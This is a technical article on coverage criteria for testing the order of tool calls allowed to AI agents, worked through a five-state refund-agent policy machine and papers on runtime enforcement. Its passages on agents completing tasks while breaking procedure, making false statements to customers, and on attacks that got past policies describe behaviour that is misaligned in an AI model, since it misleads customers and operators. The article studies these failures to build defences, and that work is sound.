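# Coverage criteria for testing the permitted action sequences of tool-using AI agents

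## AI agents, tool calls and the order of actions

An AI agent consists of a large language model and the ordinary software around it. The model works in a loop, choosing calls to outside tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to answer support requests, change bookings and pay out money. A single bad call, such as a payment to the wrong account, can do harm. Calls that are each acceptable on their own can also do harm if they come in the wrong order. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an agent that cancels a booking before the customer has confirmed and one that updates an account without having checked the caller's identity.

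Software testers have long modelled the permitted orders of actions as a network of states and transitions, then measured how much of the network their tests exercise. A coverage criterion specifies what the tests must exercise. This practice is new for agents. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) found no widely accepted standard for when a set of agent tests is adequate. Teams rely on edge cases, sampled runs and failure thresholds that each project sets.

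### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides tool use into five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools, such as one that issues refunds for a lost order. The model returns a tool call, which is the name of a tool plus arguments for it. The application runs the corresponding code, then sends the output back to the model, which returns either a final answer or more tool calls. Because the application's code carries out each call, it can also block it.

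Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for its Claude models. A quick question takes one or two rounds, a large job can chain dozens of calls, and the loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. Developers can attach hooks, which intercept a call before it runs and can change or block it. Blocking a call does not end the run. Claude receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

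An agent's action sequence is the ordered list of tool calls it makes in one run. The order can be unclear because a model can request several calls in a single reply. Anthropic's software runs calls one at a time if they modify something, and OpenAI offers a setting that limits the model to one call per reply. Without such a restriction, the order of two calls may depend on which finishes first.

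### Why a list of allowed tools does not settle the order

Both companies let developers restrict which tools a model may use. A list of permitted tools determines whether an agent may use a tool at all, and it applies in the same way to the first call and the fortieth. A developer could send a different list with each request, but the code that chooses each list would then have to keep track of a state.

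Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give a minimal example in which an agent is diagnosing a failed software release. The agent may select an unreviewed build, record a review, and route production traffic to the selected build, but it must not route production traffic to an unreviewed build. The sequence select, record, route is therefore safe, while select, route is not, even though both end in the same call. A checker that uses only the current call and a fixed list gets the same input in both cases, so it must either block the safe run or allow the unsafe one. Zhu and Wang prove this as a lemma and present it as an instance of what earlier work on access control had already established. Inspecting the final state would not prevent the violation, because the traffic has already moved by then.

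*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google that writes a separate policy for each task and checks every tool call against it. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the most restrictive workable tool list contains one tool that reads past transactions and one that sends money, and it lets the agent send any sum to anybody. A Sapien policy requires the agent to read the transactions first, and then allows a payment only if the recipient and amount match a sender and an amount in those transactions.

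The evaluation assumed that an attacker already controls the agent completely, and counted how many attacks each kind of policy still blocked. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks, tool lists stopped 83–87% of attacks and Sapien stopped 93–95%. On Toolathlon, where tasks are longer and the attacker's goals use tools that the task itself needs, the tool list stopped 32% and Sapien stopped 65%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model. These figures combine the effects of Sapien's ordering rules and its argument checks, so they do not show how much the ordering rules contribute on their own, but they are strong evidence that a tool list is not enough.

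### The refund agent

A finite state machine consists of a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a set of transitions between them. Each transition has an input that triggers it. In the variety that testers mostly use, it also has an output. When the inputs are an agent's proposed tool calls, and the machine lays down which of them the agent may make in which state, it is a policy machine. (Sapien writes its policies in a different notation and compiles them into a machine of a related kind.)

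The example used from here on is a small customer-support agent with five tools:

- `verify` checks the customer's identity.
- `look_up` opens an order.
- `confirm` records that the customer has agreed to a refund on the open order.
- `refund` pays the money.
- `close` ends the case.

Its policy machine has five states. Each cell of the table gives the next state when the machine is in the row's state and the agent proposes the column's action.

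| State | `verify` | `look_up` | `confirm` | `refund` | `close` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Verified | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Verified | refused | Order open | refused | refused | Closed |
| Order open | refused | Order open | Confirmed | refused | Closed |
| Confirmed | refused | Order open | refused | Verified | refused |
| Closed | refused | refused | refused | refused | refused |

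Of the 25 pairs of state and action, the machine permits 8 and refuses 17. A refused call leaves the state as it was.

In a routine case, the agent calls `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `refund` and `close` in that order, which moves the machine through the states Verified, Order open, Confirmed, Verified again and Closed. Because the machine returns to Verified after a refund, the agent can handle a second order for the same customer without another identity check. If the agent skips the confirmation and tries `verify`, `look_up`, `refund`, the machine is still in Order open when it receives the `refund` call, so it rejects the call.

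A less obvious case is `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `refund`. A confirmation comes before the refund, so a rule that only required one somewhere earlier in the run would allow the payment. But the customer agreed to a refund on the order that was open at the time, and the agent has since opened another. The transition from Confirmed back to Order open exists because opening a new order voids the confirmation. Any sensible allowed list for this agent would include all five tools, so it would permit every one of these sequences.

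The refund tool itself may not prevent such an error. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk to study errors of this sort. Mohammadi made its refund tool pay out even when the agent had never checked eligibility, reasoning that a real payments interface would do the same.

### Tests, oracles and coverage criteria

A test of a state machine is a sequence of inputs from the starting state, with the expected output for each. The textbook chapter *Testing from Finite State Machines* uses the example of a French telephone directory service. The tester dials, presses keys in a set order and listens for the right recorded message after each input. A test for the refund agent might be `verify`/allowed, `look_up`/allowed, `refund`/refused.

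The oracle is whatever decides whether a test run passed. In that last example it is trivial, since it compares three answers with three cells of the table. Judging a real model's run is harder. Huo and colleagues point out that the same request can produce several acceptable responses, so there is often no single expected output to compare against.

An oracle for the order of actions also has to read the actions themselves, not just the request and the agent's final reply. Mohammadi took correct runs of the support desk and planted one fault in each copy, such as a refund without the eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply to the customer unchanged. A language model that judged runs from the request and the reply alone flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs in those four groups, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often. Given the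 full list of steps and told to check each one, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

The standard definition of a coverage criterion is a rule or set of rules that imposes requirements on a set of tests (Praphamontripong, 2024). The simplest criterion for a state machine requires that the tests together visit every state. Coverage is the share of required items, in this case states, that at least one test reaches. The three-call test above visits three of the refund agent's five states, so on its own it achieves 60% coverage.

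Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, count a forbidden call as covered only if the test produced explicit evidence that the restriction was enforced, such as a recorded rejection. If the agent never tried the forbidden call, the run does not show that anything would have stopped it. They also warn that full coverage shows that the tests have exercised the declared structure, but does not guarantee correct or safe behaviour.

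### The rule, the code and the model

"Testing the refund agent" can mean testing the policy machine, the enforcer or the live agent, and a pass means something different for each. Testing the policy machine checks whether the rule is right. The enforcer is the ordinary code that checks each proposed call against the policy machine and allows or refuses it. In the live agent, a real model chooses the calls.

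To test the policy machine, a tester takes a sequence of actions, checks whether the machine permits it, and asks whoever is responsible for refunds whether that is the result they want. For example, suppose a customer agrees to a refund, then changes their mind and wants to leave. The machine is in Confirmed, where it doesn't permit `close`, so the agent has to look up an order again before it can end the case. This may be intentional, though it looks more like an oversight, and the tester can't tell which from the table. A passed test means that the rule matches what the responsible person wants for that one sequence.

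Rules can be wrong, often because they are too strict. Sapien has a language model write its policies, and with them the agent completed between 1 and 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than with no policy, depending on the model. Tiffany and colleagues traced some of the failures to a policy that expected "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury", and others to policies that left out a tool the agent needed for reading. This problem remains even when enforcement is mathematically proven. Zhu and Wang prove that their enforcement mechanism keeps an agent within an approved contract, but state that they cannot guarantee the contract is a good one.

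The enforcer is the easiest of the three to test. It is deterministic code, so a test that passes will keep passing unless somebody changes something, and the table gives the right answer for every cell. A pass means that the code applied the rule as written on the tested sequence, so an enforcer that correctly applies a wrong rule still passes. Testing the checking function alone also won't reveal calls that bypass the enforcer. Tiffany and colleagues and Zhu and Wang both have to assume that every call goes through it.

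With a live model, we also need to ask which actions the model attempts and whether it completes the task. An enforcer can work flawlessly even if the customer never gets the refund. Tiffany and colleagues make the same point about Sapien. If an attacker persuades the agent to stop working, the agent makes no forbidden call, so the enforcer has nothing to refuse.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) shows that an agent can make mistakes even when its enforcer works correctly. The enforcer refused 63 calls by a Qwen3.6-35B agent in 29 conversation turns, and in 22 of those turns the agent tried again after the refusal. The enforcer did not block another 36 errors, in which the user asked for a step whose prerequisites were missing and the agent carried out the prerequisites itself before the step. Each call was therefore valid when the agent made it. The refund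 agent could make the same error if a customer demanded the money and the model called `confirm` without asking the customer anything, then called `refund`. The enforcer would correctly allow both calls, so a test of the enforcer would pass, but a test of the live agent ought to fail.

An agent can complete a task without following the procedure. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs by three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and concluded that 27–78% of the reported successes concealed a violation. These violations include false statements to the customer, not only errors in the order of actions. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfectly scored runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The procedure was strict, and even forbade sending text and a tool call in the same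 message, which would matter to few customers.

In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the narrower question of whether each call could execute when the agent made it. On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, GPT-5.4 agents working from an unchecked plan reached the right outcome in 94% of tasks, but only 47% of their runs were free of invalid calls. When a verifier checked the plan beforehand, the share of runs without invalid calls rose to 94%. A policy may still forbid a call that can execute, so these results do not measure rule-following directly, but they are the clearest evidence of the three that checking only the outcome can miss a faulty sequence of calls.

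A passed test of the live agent therefore means that the model kept to the permitted order and completed the task in that run, provided the oracle checked both. This is a weaker result than a pass for the enforcer. Huo and colleagues note that the same agent test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the system. Lin and colleagues stress that the deployed agent is the model combined with its prompts, policies, tools and guardrails, and that an edit to any one of them can silently break a workflow that previously passed its tests.

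## Writing permitted sequences as a state machine

A policy about the order of actions is usually first written in sentences. The refund agent's might read: check the customer's identity first; refund only the open order, and only after the customer has agreed; treat the agreement as void if another order is opened; don't end the case while an agreed refund is unpaid. Someone has to turn these sentences into states and transitions before coverage can be measured, and how they do so determines which states and transitions there are to count.

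### How much memory a policy needs

The failed software release showed why a fixed list of allowed tools can't enforce an order. Zhu and Wang prove this with two actions, a and b, and a policy that permits exactly three sequences: nothing, a alone and b alone. The list must include both actions because each is permitted alone, but whether b should be allowed depends on whether a has already happened.

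Adding one bit of memory fixes this. A machine with two states, "nothing done" and "done", permits exactly those three sequences if it allows either action in the first state and no action in the second.

For larger policies, the amount of memory the state machine needs depends on residuals, a standard notion that Zhu and Wang also use. The residual of a history is the set of continuations that the policy still permits after it. Two histories can share a state if and only if they have the same residual, because the state only has to determine what the agent may do from then on.

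For the refund agent, the search starts from the empty history, after which only `verify` is permitted. After `verify`, the agent may open an order or end the case. This is a new residual, so it gets a new state, Verified. Opening an order gives another new state, and so on. After `refund`, the agent may open an order or end the case, just as after `verify`, so this history leads back to Verified. The search ends with the five states of the table. For some policies the search never ends, because their rules have infinitely many residuals and no finite machine can represent them.

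### Sapien, from expression to automaton

Filling in a table of 25 cells is tedious, and a real agent may have hundreds of tools. A Sapien policy is instead a regular expression, the notation that programmers use for searching text, with tool calls in place of letters. A call pattern names a tool and can restrict its arguments. A dot puts one part after another, a plus sign offers a choice, and a star repeats a part any number of times, including none. A double bar interleaves two parts in any way that preserves the order within each. The figure 1 stands for doing nothing. The refund agent's whole policy then fits on one line:

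`verify . ((look_up . confirm)* . look_up . (1 + confirm . refund))* . close`

Sapien allows a call if the calls so far, followed by the new one, form the beginning of some sequence that fits the expression.

To check this quickly, Sapien translates the expression into a nondeterministic finite automaton, a machine that can be in several states at once. Each call pattern becomes two states with a transition between them. Sequence, choice and repetition connect these pieces with empty moves, which the automaton makes without any call. Interleaving pairs every state of one part with every state of the other, so the number of states is the product of the two parts' state counts.

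The refund policy shows why tracking several states at once is useful. After `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, the confirmation may belong to the starred pair near the front, meaning the agent is about to drop this order for another, or it may belong to `confirm . refund`. The enforcer keeps both possibilities open. A `look_up` leaves only the first, a `refund` leaves only the second, and `close` fits neither, so the enforcer refuses it. Together, the two possibilities correspond to the single state Confirmed in the table, so counting the automaton's states gives a different total from counting the table's rows for the same policy.

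A rule such as "refund the amount on the invoice you just read" depends on the calls' arguments and results as well as their order. Sapien can save a call's arguments and result in a variable, and a later pattern can use a short Python function to check a new call's arguments against the saved values. The enforcer then has to track pairs of an automaton state and the values saved on the way there. Tiffany and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, in either order. Each job is a search followed by an action.

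1. The agent searches for "Bob". This could be the search for either job, so the enforcer records two pairs.
2. The agent searches for "Acme". Each pair takes its remaining search. Both pairs are now in the same automaton state, but with the two search results swapped.
3. The agent forwards message 9. The policy requires this to be an Acme invoice from the results saved for the invoice job. Only one pair passes, and the enforcer discards the other.
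4. The agent replies to message 7, and the enforcer checks the reply against the surviving pair.

If no pair matches a proposed call, the enforcer refuses it and tells the agent which condition failed. The second step complicates testing because two pairs shared an automaton state but permitted different calls, so a suite that visits every automaton state can miss some of the behaviour. Sapien can also leave part of a policy blank and fill it in during the run, for example once the agent has fetched the to-do list the user asked it to work through. Testers can't count the transitions in that part beforehand.

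The attacks that Sapien failed to block give some indication of how hard policies are to write. Tiffany and colleagues paired tasks with attackers' goals, 949 pairs on AgentDojo and 212 on Toolathlon, and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would reach the goal. They checked whether the policy forbade a tool that the attack needed, replayed any known attacks, and had an adversarial agent search for a way through. They settled the remaining cases by hand. More than four fifths of the successful attacks depended on meaning, such as the wording of an email that the agent was allowed to send, so an ordering rule can't catch them. But 16% of the successes on Toolathlon, and 1.8% on AgentDojo, came from policies that were looser than the notation required. Often the policy named only a repository or a folder when it could have named the exact file.

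Policies were also too strict. On Toolathlon with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien refused about two calls per task, and the agent resolved 84% of the refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, refusals were rarer but more harmful. The agent followed only 17 of 54 refusals with a permitted call, and 11 of the 20 affected tasks failed. The refused call was usually the change the task required, and the agent had no other way to make it. Still, Sapien reduced overall task completion only slightly. On 20 Toolathlon tasks with four models each, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs under Sapien and 45 without a policy. The effect on time was larger. Tasks on the full Toolathlon took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien, including 148 seconds to write the policy, compared with 548 seconds without a policy.

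### Tools as nodes or states of the world

A simpler way to draw permitted sequences is to make each tool a node and draw an arrow from one tool to another if the second may directly follow the first. Several systems use such graphs to plan the practice conversations they generate for training models. Fainman, Kadlecová and colleagues (2026) object in *Turnslide* that such a graph records only the last call. Their own generator uses a state machine whose states describe the world.

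Their example is a car with three yes-or-no properties: whether the doors are locked, whether the brake pedal is down, and whether the engine is running. `startEngine` has a guard, a condition that must hold before the call is available. The doors must be locked and the brake pedal down. `lockDoors` and `pressBrakePedal` have no guard, and each flips its own property. If the last call was `pressBrakePedal`, a tool graph doesn't show whether the doors are locked. The state machine has eight states, one for each combination of the three properties. With these three tools it permits 18 of the 24 pairs of state and call, so a tester could correctly report the number of things to cover as three, counting tools, or 18, counting permitted pairs.

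The refund agent is simple enough for a tool graph. Each of its five tools always leads to the same state, wherever the machine permits the call, so the last permitted call identifies the state. But the graph needs six nodes (a start and five tools) and ten arrows, while the policy machine has five states and eight transitions. The extra arrows appear because `verify` and `refund` both lead to Verified but are separate nodes. A suite can therefore cover all eight transitions without ever trying to close a case after a refund, as long as it closes one straight after `verify`. If the agent also had a `search_help` tool that the policy permitted everywhere, the graph could no longer track the state, because the last call before the next action might be a help search, which doesn't show whether the customer has agreed to anything.

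The state machine's measured advantage over the tool graph is modest. Fainman and colleagues trained two small models on conversations generated from each kind of plan. Compared with training on conversations generated without a planned sequence, the state machine raised accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and the tool graph by 7.9, averaged over five sets of tools. The standard errors are about 3 points, so the difference between the two could be due to chance. The state machine did better where preconditions matter, as in stock trading (54.2% of conversations fully correct against 41.5%), and somewhat worse on file operations, which have few preconditions. These results concern training data, so they are only indirect evidence about testing.

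Turnslide is more useful here for its rule that a property belongs in the state only if some tool's availability or effect depends on it. Everything else is data. A switch that one tool turns on and another turns off is data if no tool behaves differently as a result. In the refund agent, the size of a refund is data, but it would become part of the state if large refunds needed a manager's approval.

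### Machines that choose the next step

The machines so far permit or refuse what an agent proposes, whereas those in *HEXIS* (WorldBuilder013 and Li, 2026) decide what happens next. *HEXIS* compiles a skill, which is a document of instructions for an agent, into an extended finite state machine (one with variables). Each state is an operation that prompts the model, asks it to pick a verdict from a fixed set, or runs a tool. When the operation finishes, the software checks the outgoing transitions in order and takes the first whose guard, a true-or-false test on the variables, is true. The last guard in every list is always true.

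Across four benchmarks and four models, agents driven this way succeeded 16.2 percentage points more often on average than agents that received the skill as text. The gain comes from having software run the machine, because a model that has been told the procedure doesn't reliably follow it. With one of the models, WorldBuilder013 and Li wrote the compiled machine out as instructions and left the model to track its own position. Success was 16.8 points lower than when software ran the machine, and the share of runs that met every mechanically checkable requirement was 28.0 points lower. The test sets were small, with 51 to 121 tasks each, but these gaps are large.

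The compiled machines have only 12 to 17 states and 19 to 35 transitions, but guards make them harder to cover than their size suggests. In the machine for mathematics questions, which has 19 transitions, the agent writes its answer to a file, reads the file back and judges whether the two match. The machine enters the judging state only while a retry counter is below two. Each of the three possible verdicts has its own transition for when the counter is below two, and a fourth, default transition covers all other cases. No other cases can occur, so no run can take the fourth transition, and the best possible suite covers 18 of the 19. A tester has to read the guards to discover this, because the diagram still shows an arrow for the default transition.

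### Rules without a drawn machine

A policy can also remain a set of rules, as in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which writes its rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A permit rule marks a call as allowable in principle, a requirement rule adds a condition, and a forbid rule blocks the call. The enforcer allows a call if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no forbid applies, and no rule fails to evaluate, for instance because data is missing.

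Three operators let rules describe the past. PREVIOUS refers to the preceding relevant event, ONCE is true if something has ever happened, and SINCE is true if a condition has held continuously from some earlier event until now. For the refund agent, the rule "ONCE `confirm`" fails when the agent switches orders after a confirmation, while "No `look_up` and no `refund` SINCE `confirm`" reproduces the policy machine's behaviour.

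This approach defines the state implicitly, as the data the rules check, which are the current database and the record of past events. The natural thing to count is therefore rules. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 of them for the 43 tools in three customer-service domains of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They also proved that the enforcer's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules. Without the enforcer, agents based on five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, in 1,390 runs. With it they made none, as expected from the proof. Task success fell from 72.7% without the enforcer to 70.9% when refusals came with an explanation, a drop that could be due to chance. It fell to 68.9% when refusals came without one, which was probably a real effect.

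The table sets out what a tester would be counting in each notation. The sizes refer to the examples above.

| Notation | State | Transition | Guard | Size of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy machine | Set of histories with the same permitted continuations | Permitted tool call | None beyond the current state | 5 states, 8 transitions |
| Sapien | Position in the expression, paired with saved values | Tool call that fits a pattern | Test on the call's arguments | 9 positions, 12 transitions (invoice and reply) |
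| Turnslide | Combination of properties of the world | Tool call and the properties it changes | Properties that must hold first | 8 states, 18 transitions (car) |
| HEXIS | Operation to carry out, paired with variable values | Move to the next operation | Test on the variables | 12 operations, 19 transitions (mathematics) |
| LEANGUARD | Database and record of past events | Allowed tool call | All the rules that apply to the call | 45 rules (customer service) |

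### When the machine is wrong

Suppose the refund table mistakenly keeps the machine in Confirmed after `look_up`, when it should return the machine to Order open. The table still has five reachable states, eight permitted transitions and 17 refusals. A test generator using this table will produce the sequence `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `refund`, with "allowed" as the expected result of every call. An enforcer using the same table will allow every call. The test passes and coverage reaches 100%, but the company refunds an order that the customer never discussed.

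Omissions spread in the same way. If the table lacks `close` in Verified, the derived suite will contain a test that passes only if the enforcer refuses `close` after a completed refund. If a programmer later notices the omission and fixes only the enforcer, that test will fail, and the failure will look like a bug in the fix. Tests derived from a machine can detect disagreement between the machine and the code, but not a mistake that both share.

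Such slips are easy to make, and one appears in Turnslide's instructions to the language model that builds its machines. In a worked example about pausing an order, one transition, as printed, removes the value "paused" from an order that is being processed and then adds "paused", which leaves the order both processing and paused. Fainman and colleagues don't verify the finished machines, and they acknowledge that errors in them could carry over into the generated data.

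Hand-checked rules have gaps too. Sankar and colleagues reviewed and corrected their Lean rules by hand, then had a language model judge the guarded runs against the original written policy. The model flagged 182 calls that the enforcer had allowed. Many of these flags were errors, but 69 involved behaviour that no Lean rule covered, including 23 transfers to a human agent. Some of the 69 weren't covered by the written policy either. Two other rules were stricter than the written policy and accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that the enforcer stopped. The proof was still sound, because it concerns the Lean rules and not the written policy.

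HEXIS has two defences that also work for policy machines, and they catch different mistakes. One uses the graph to check the order of actions. To confirm that `refund` always comes after `confirm`, a tester deletes every `confirm` transition and checks whether the machine can still reach a `refund`. This would catch a table that permitted `refund` in the Order open state. It would miss the mistake with `look_up`, because that table still requires one confirmation before any refund.

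The other defence is to replay recorded runs of correct behaviour. Replaying the routine refund case would reveal the missing `close`. Replay would expose the `look_up` slip only if the recordings included a customer who agreed to a refund, switched to another order, and then agreed again or left. It would never expose the extra `refund`, because a machine that permits everything the skill does, and more, still accepts every correct run. WorldBuilder013 and Li note this limit in their analysis. A machine recovered from an agent's observed behaviour has a related problem, since it includes whatever the agent did, right or wrong.

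To catch a machine that is too permissive, testers therefore need sequences that somebody knows to be forbidden without relying on the machine. For the refund agent, someone who knows the refund rules would have to write down the sequence `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `refund` and mark the last call "refuse" without consulting the table.

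## Covering states, transitions, paths and refusals

Even if the refund table is right, a tester still has to decide how much of it the tests should cover. Textbooks treat the machine as a graph, with states as nodes and transitions as edges, so they often call all-states coverage "node coverage" and all-transitions coverage "edge coverage". *Overview of Test Coverage Criteria for Test Case Generation* (Rechtberger, Bures and Ahmed, 2022) compares 14 criteria for such graphs. One criterion implies another if every test suite that meets the first also meets the second.

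### Every state

The all-states criterion requires the tests together to visit every state. For the refund agent, one test is enough. The sequence `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `close` visits all five states but never calls `refund`, the only action that moves money. The routine case, which includes a refund, also visits all five states in five actions. The criterion doesn't distinguish between the two because `refund` leads back to Verified, which every test reaches with its first permitted call.

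Shortest-path coverage is stricter about the route. It requires one shortest sequence from the start to each state, and a breadth-first search finds them. The search lists the states one action away from the start, then any new states one action beyond those, and so on, and records the transition that first reached each state. For the refund agent it finds Verified in the first round, Order open and Closed in the second, and Confirmed in the third. The path to Order open is the beginning of the path to Confirmed, so two tests suffice:

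- `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`
- `verify`, `close`

The search examines each state and each transition once, so its running time is proportional to their total number, and it is fast even for large machines. But it keeps only one incoming transition for each state other than the start, so the suite always covers one fewer transition than there are states. Here it covers 4 of the 8 transitions and again misses `refund`.

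These tests also end wherever their paths end, and the first one leaves a customer with an agreed refund that nobody has paid. Rechtberger, Bures and colleagues (2022) object in *Novel Strategy Generating Variable-Length State Machine Test Paths* that most generators let a test start or end in any state, although only some states are sensible choices in practice. If every refund test has to end with a closed case, the first test needs two more actions.

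### Every transition

All-transitions requires the tests to take every permitted transition. It implies all-states, because a test can't take a transition without visiting the states at both ends. The refund agent needs at least two tests, because two transitions lead into Closed and none leads out. The following pair takes all eight transitions in eleven actions:

- `verify`, `look_up`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `refund`, `close`
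- `verify`, `look_up`, `close`

All-transitions coverage doesn't imply shortest-path coverage. The first test reaches Confirmed only after an unnecessary second `look_up`, and neither test closes the case straight after `verify`.

A generator can find a smallest test suite by solving the Chinese postman problem, which means finding the shortest round trip that covers every street at least once. The steps for the refund agent are as follows.

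1. Add a reset edge from Closed to Start, to represent the beginning of a new test. The graph now has nine edges, and every state is reachable from every other.
2. Compare the number of edges leaving each state with the number arriving. Confirmed has one arriving and two leaving. Closed has two arriving and one leaving, the reset. The other three states balance.
3. Duplicate a shortest path from the state with too many arrivals to the state with too many departures. This path is reset, `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`.
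4. Every state now balances, so there is a tour that uses each edge and each duplicate exactly once. Cut the tour at the resets.

Nine edges and four duplicates make 13 steps. Two of those steps are resets, so the suite has 11 actions, the fewest that can cover all eight transitions.

The balanced graph has several such tours. Another one gives the routine refund case plus `verify`, `look_up`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `close`, in which the customer agrees to a refund, switches to another order and leaves. This suite also has eleven actions and is probably the better choice, since a person can recognise both cases. Rechtberger, Bures and colleagues point out that long tests are hard to maintain and that a defect in the middle of one leaves the rest untested. They add that with very short tests, much of the time goes to setup. *Graph Coverage Web Application* (Xu, Li and colleagues,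 2007), the companion software to a standard testing textbook, lets the user choose between an algorithm that produces many short tests and one that produces fewer, longer ones.

When many states are unbalanced, deciding which surplus to match with which shortage in the third step takes most of the time. *An experimental analysis of a near-optimal graph-based test generation algorithm* (Beyazıt and Demeyer, 2023) gives the running time as O(|V|³ᵏ), where |V| is the number of states and k is the number of consecutive transitions to cover. For single transitions, k is 1, so doubling the number of states can multiply the running time by eight.

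### Pairs and longer sequences

Transition-pair coverage requires tests to exercise every pair of transitions in which the second can directly follow the first. The refund agent has three transitions into Order open, each with three possible successors. Two transitions lead into Verified and one into Confirmed, each with two possible successors. The two transitions into Closed have none. This gives 9 + 4 + 2 = 15 pairs.

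The first eleven-action suite above covers 8 of the 15. One that it misses is `refund` followed by `look_up`, which begins a second order for the same customer, and the machine was designed to allow exactly that. Five pairs end in Closed, so covering all 15 takes at least five tests. The smallest suite has 28 actions:

- `verify`, `close`
- `verify`, `look_up`, `close`
- `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `refund`, `close`
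- `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `refund`, `look_up`, `look_up`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `close`
- `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `look_up`, `close`

The postman algorithm also works for pairs of consecutive transitions. The generator first builds a larger graph in which each edge represents one such pair from the original graph, then finds a tour of the new graph. For pairs, doubling the number of states can multiply the work by 64.

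A weaker suite incidentally covers fewer of the longer sequences when each state offers more choices. Beyazıt and Demeyer generated random graphs of 5 to 50 states. With three transitions leaving every state, a suite built for one sequence length covered 43% of the sequences one transition longer. Coverage fell to 32% with four transitions and 25% with five. The refund agent averages fewer than two permitted actions per state, which helps explain why its all-transitions suite covers 53% of the pairs. For an agent with dozens of tools available in most states, that share would probably be much lower.

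Testers often name these criteria by the number of switches from one transition to the next. All-transitions is 0-switch coverage, transition pairs are 1-switch, and N-switch coverage requires every sequence of N+1 transitions. The refund agent has 26 sequences of three transitions, 48 of four and 89 of five. Covering every sequence of one length guarantees covering the shorter ones only if every shorter sequence can be extended to that length. The sequence `verify`, `close` can't be extended, because no transition leads into Start or out of Closed, so a suite built only from sequences of exactly three transitions could leave it out. Textbook definitions avoid this problem by requiring paths of length "up to" some number. Johnson-Matthews (2024) justifies that wording in *Graph Coverage* with graphs that have only one node or one edge.

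Covering every path is impossible here, because the customer can keep opening orders forever.

### Simple paths, prime paths and round trips

A coverage criterion can limit loops by fixing the path length or by restricting repetition. A simple path visits no state twice, except that it may end where it began. According to the documentation of petgraph, a graph library for Rust, the number of simple paths grows in the worst case with the factorial of the number of nodes. A prime path is a simple path that isn't part of a longer simple path, so a suite that covers the prime paths covers all the simple ones. In a seven-node example, Praphamontripong counts 31 simple paths but only 9 prime paths.

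The refund agent has 12 prime paths, six of which are loops. Prime-path coverage implies all-transitions coverage, but prime-path and transition-pair coverage do not imply each other. Five of the 15 transition pairs include the `look_up` loop from Order open back to itself, which prime-path coverage requires a test to take only once. The 28-action suite covers every pair but never calls `refund`, `look_up`, `confirm` in a row. That sequence is the prime path from Confirmed through Verified and Order open back to Confirmed, which the agent follows when the same customer wants a second refund. The longest prime path has three transitions, so covering all sequences of up to three transitions would satisfy both criteria.

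A round trip is a prime path that starts and ends in the same state. Simple round-trip coverage requires at least one round trip for each state that has any, and complete round-trip coverage requires every round trip. One ten-action test contains all six of the refund agent's round trips: `verify`, `look_up`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `refund`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `refund`. The test never closes the case, so even complete round-trip coverage doesn't imply all-states coverage.

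| Criterion | Items to cover on the refund agent | Implies |
|---|---|---|
| All-states | 5 states | None of the others |
| Shortest-path | 5 paths, one of them empty | All-states |
| All-transitions (0-switch) | 8 transitions | All-states |
| Transition pairs (1-switch) | 15 pairs | All-transitions |
| Complete round-trip | 6 loops | Simple round-trip |
| Prime-path | 12 paths | All-transitions, complete round-trip |
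| Sequences of up to three transitions | 26 sequences of three, plus `verify`, `close` | Transition pairs, prime-path |

### Refused calls

All the suites so far contain only permitted sequences, so an enforcer that never checked the table and allowed every call would pass them all. Longer sequences don't help, because a permitted sequence contains no forbidden calls. The suites therefore don't test whether the enforcer refuses forbidden calls, which is the reason for having it.

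The usual remedy is to test the completed machine instead. For each of the 17 "refused" cells in the table, the tester adds a transition that outputs "refused" and returns to the same state. The completed machine has 25 transitions, one for each cell, so a suite that covers only the eight permitted transitions covers 32% of them. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's rule about forbidden calls applies the same idea to multi-agent workflows.

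Each of the 25 transitions leads to a state with five possible next actions, which makes 125 pairs. Only 15 of these consist of two permitted calls. Another 25 have a permitted call followed by a refused one, 22 have a refused call followed by a permitted one, and 63 have two refused calls. The 22 are valuable because they test whether the enforcer still works correctly after a refusal. For example, if the agent tries `refund` in Order open and is refused, the enforcer should still allow a call to `confirm`. A checklist in lecture slides from York University (2009) requires that an illegal event not corrupt the machine, which may keep its last good state, reset to a valid one or shut down safely. The refund agent's table requires the enforcer to keep its state.

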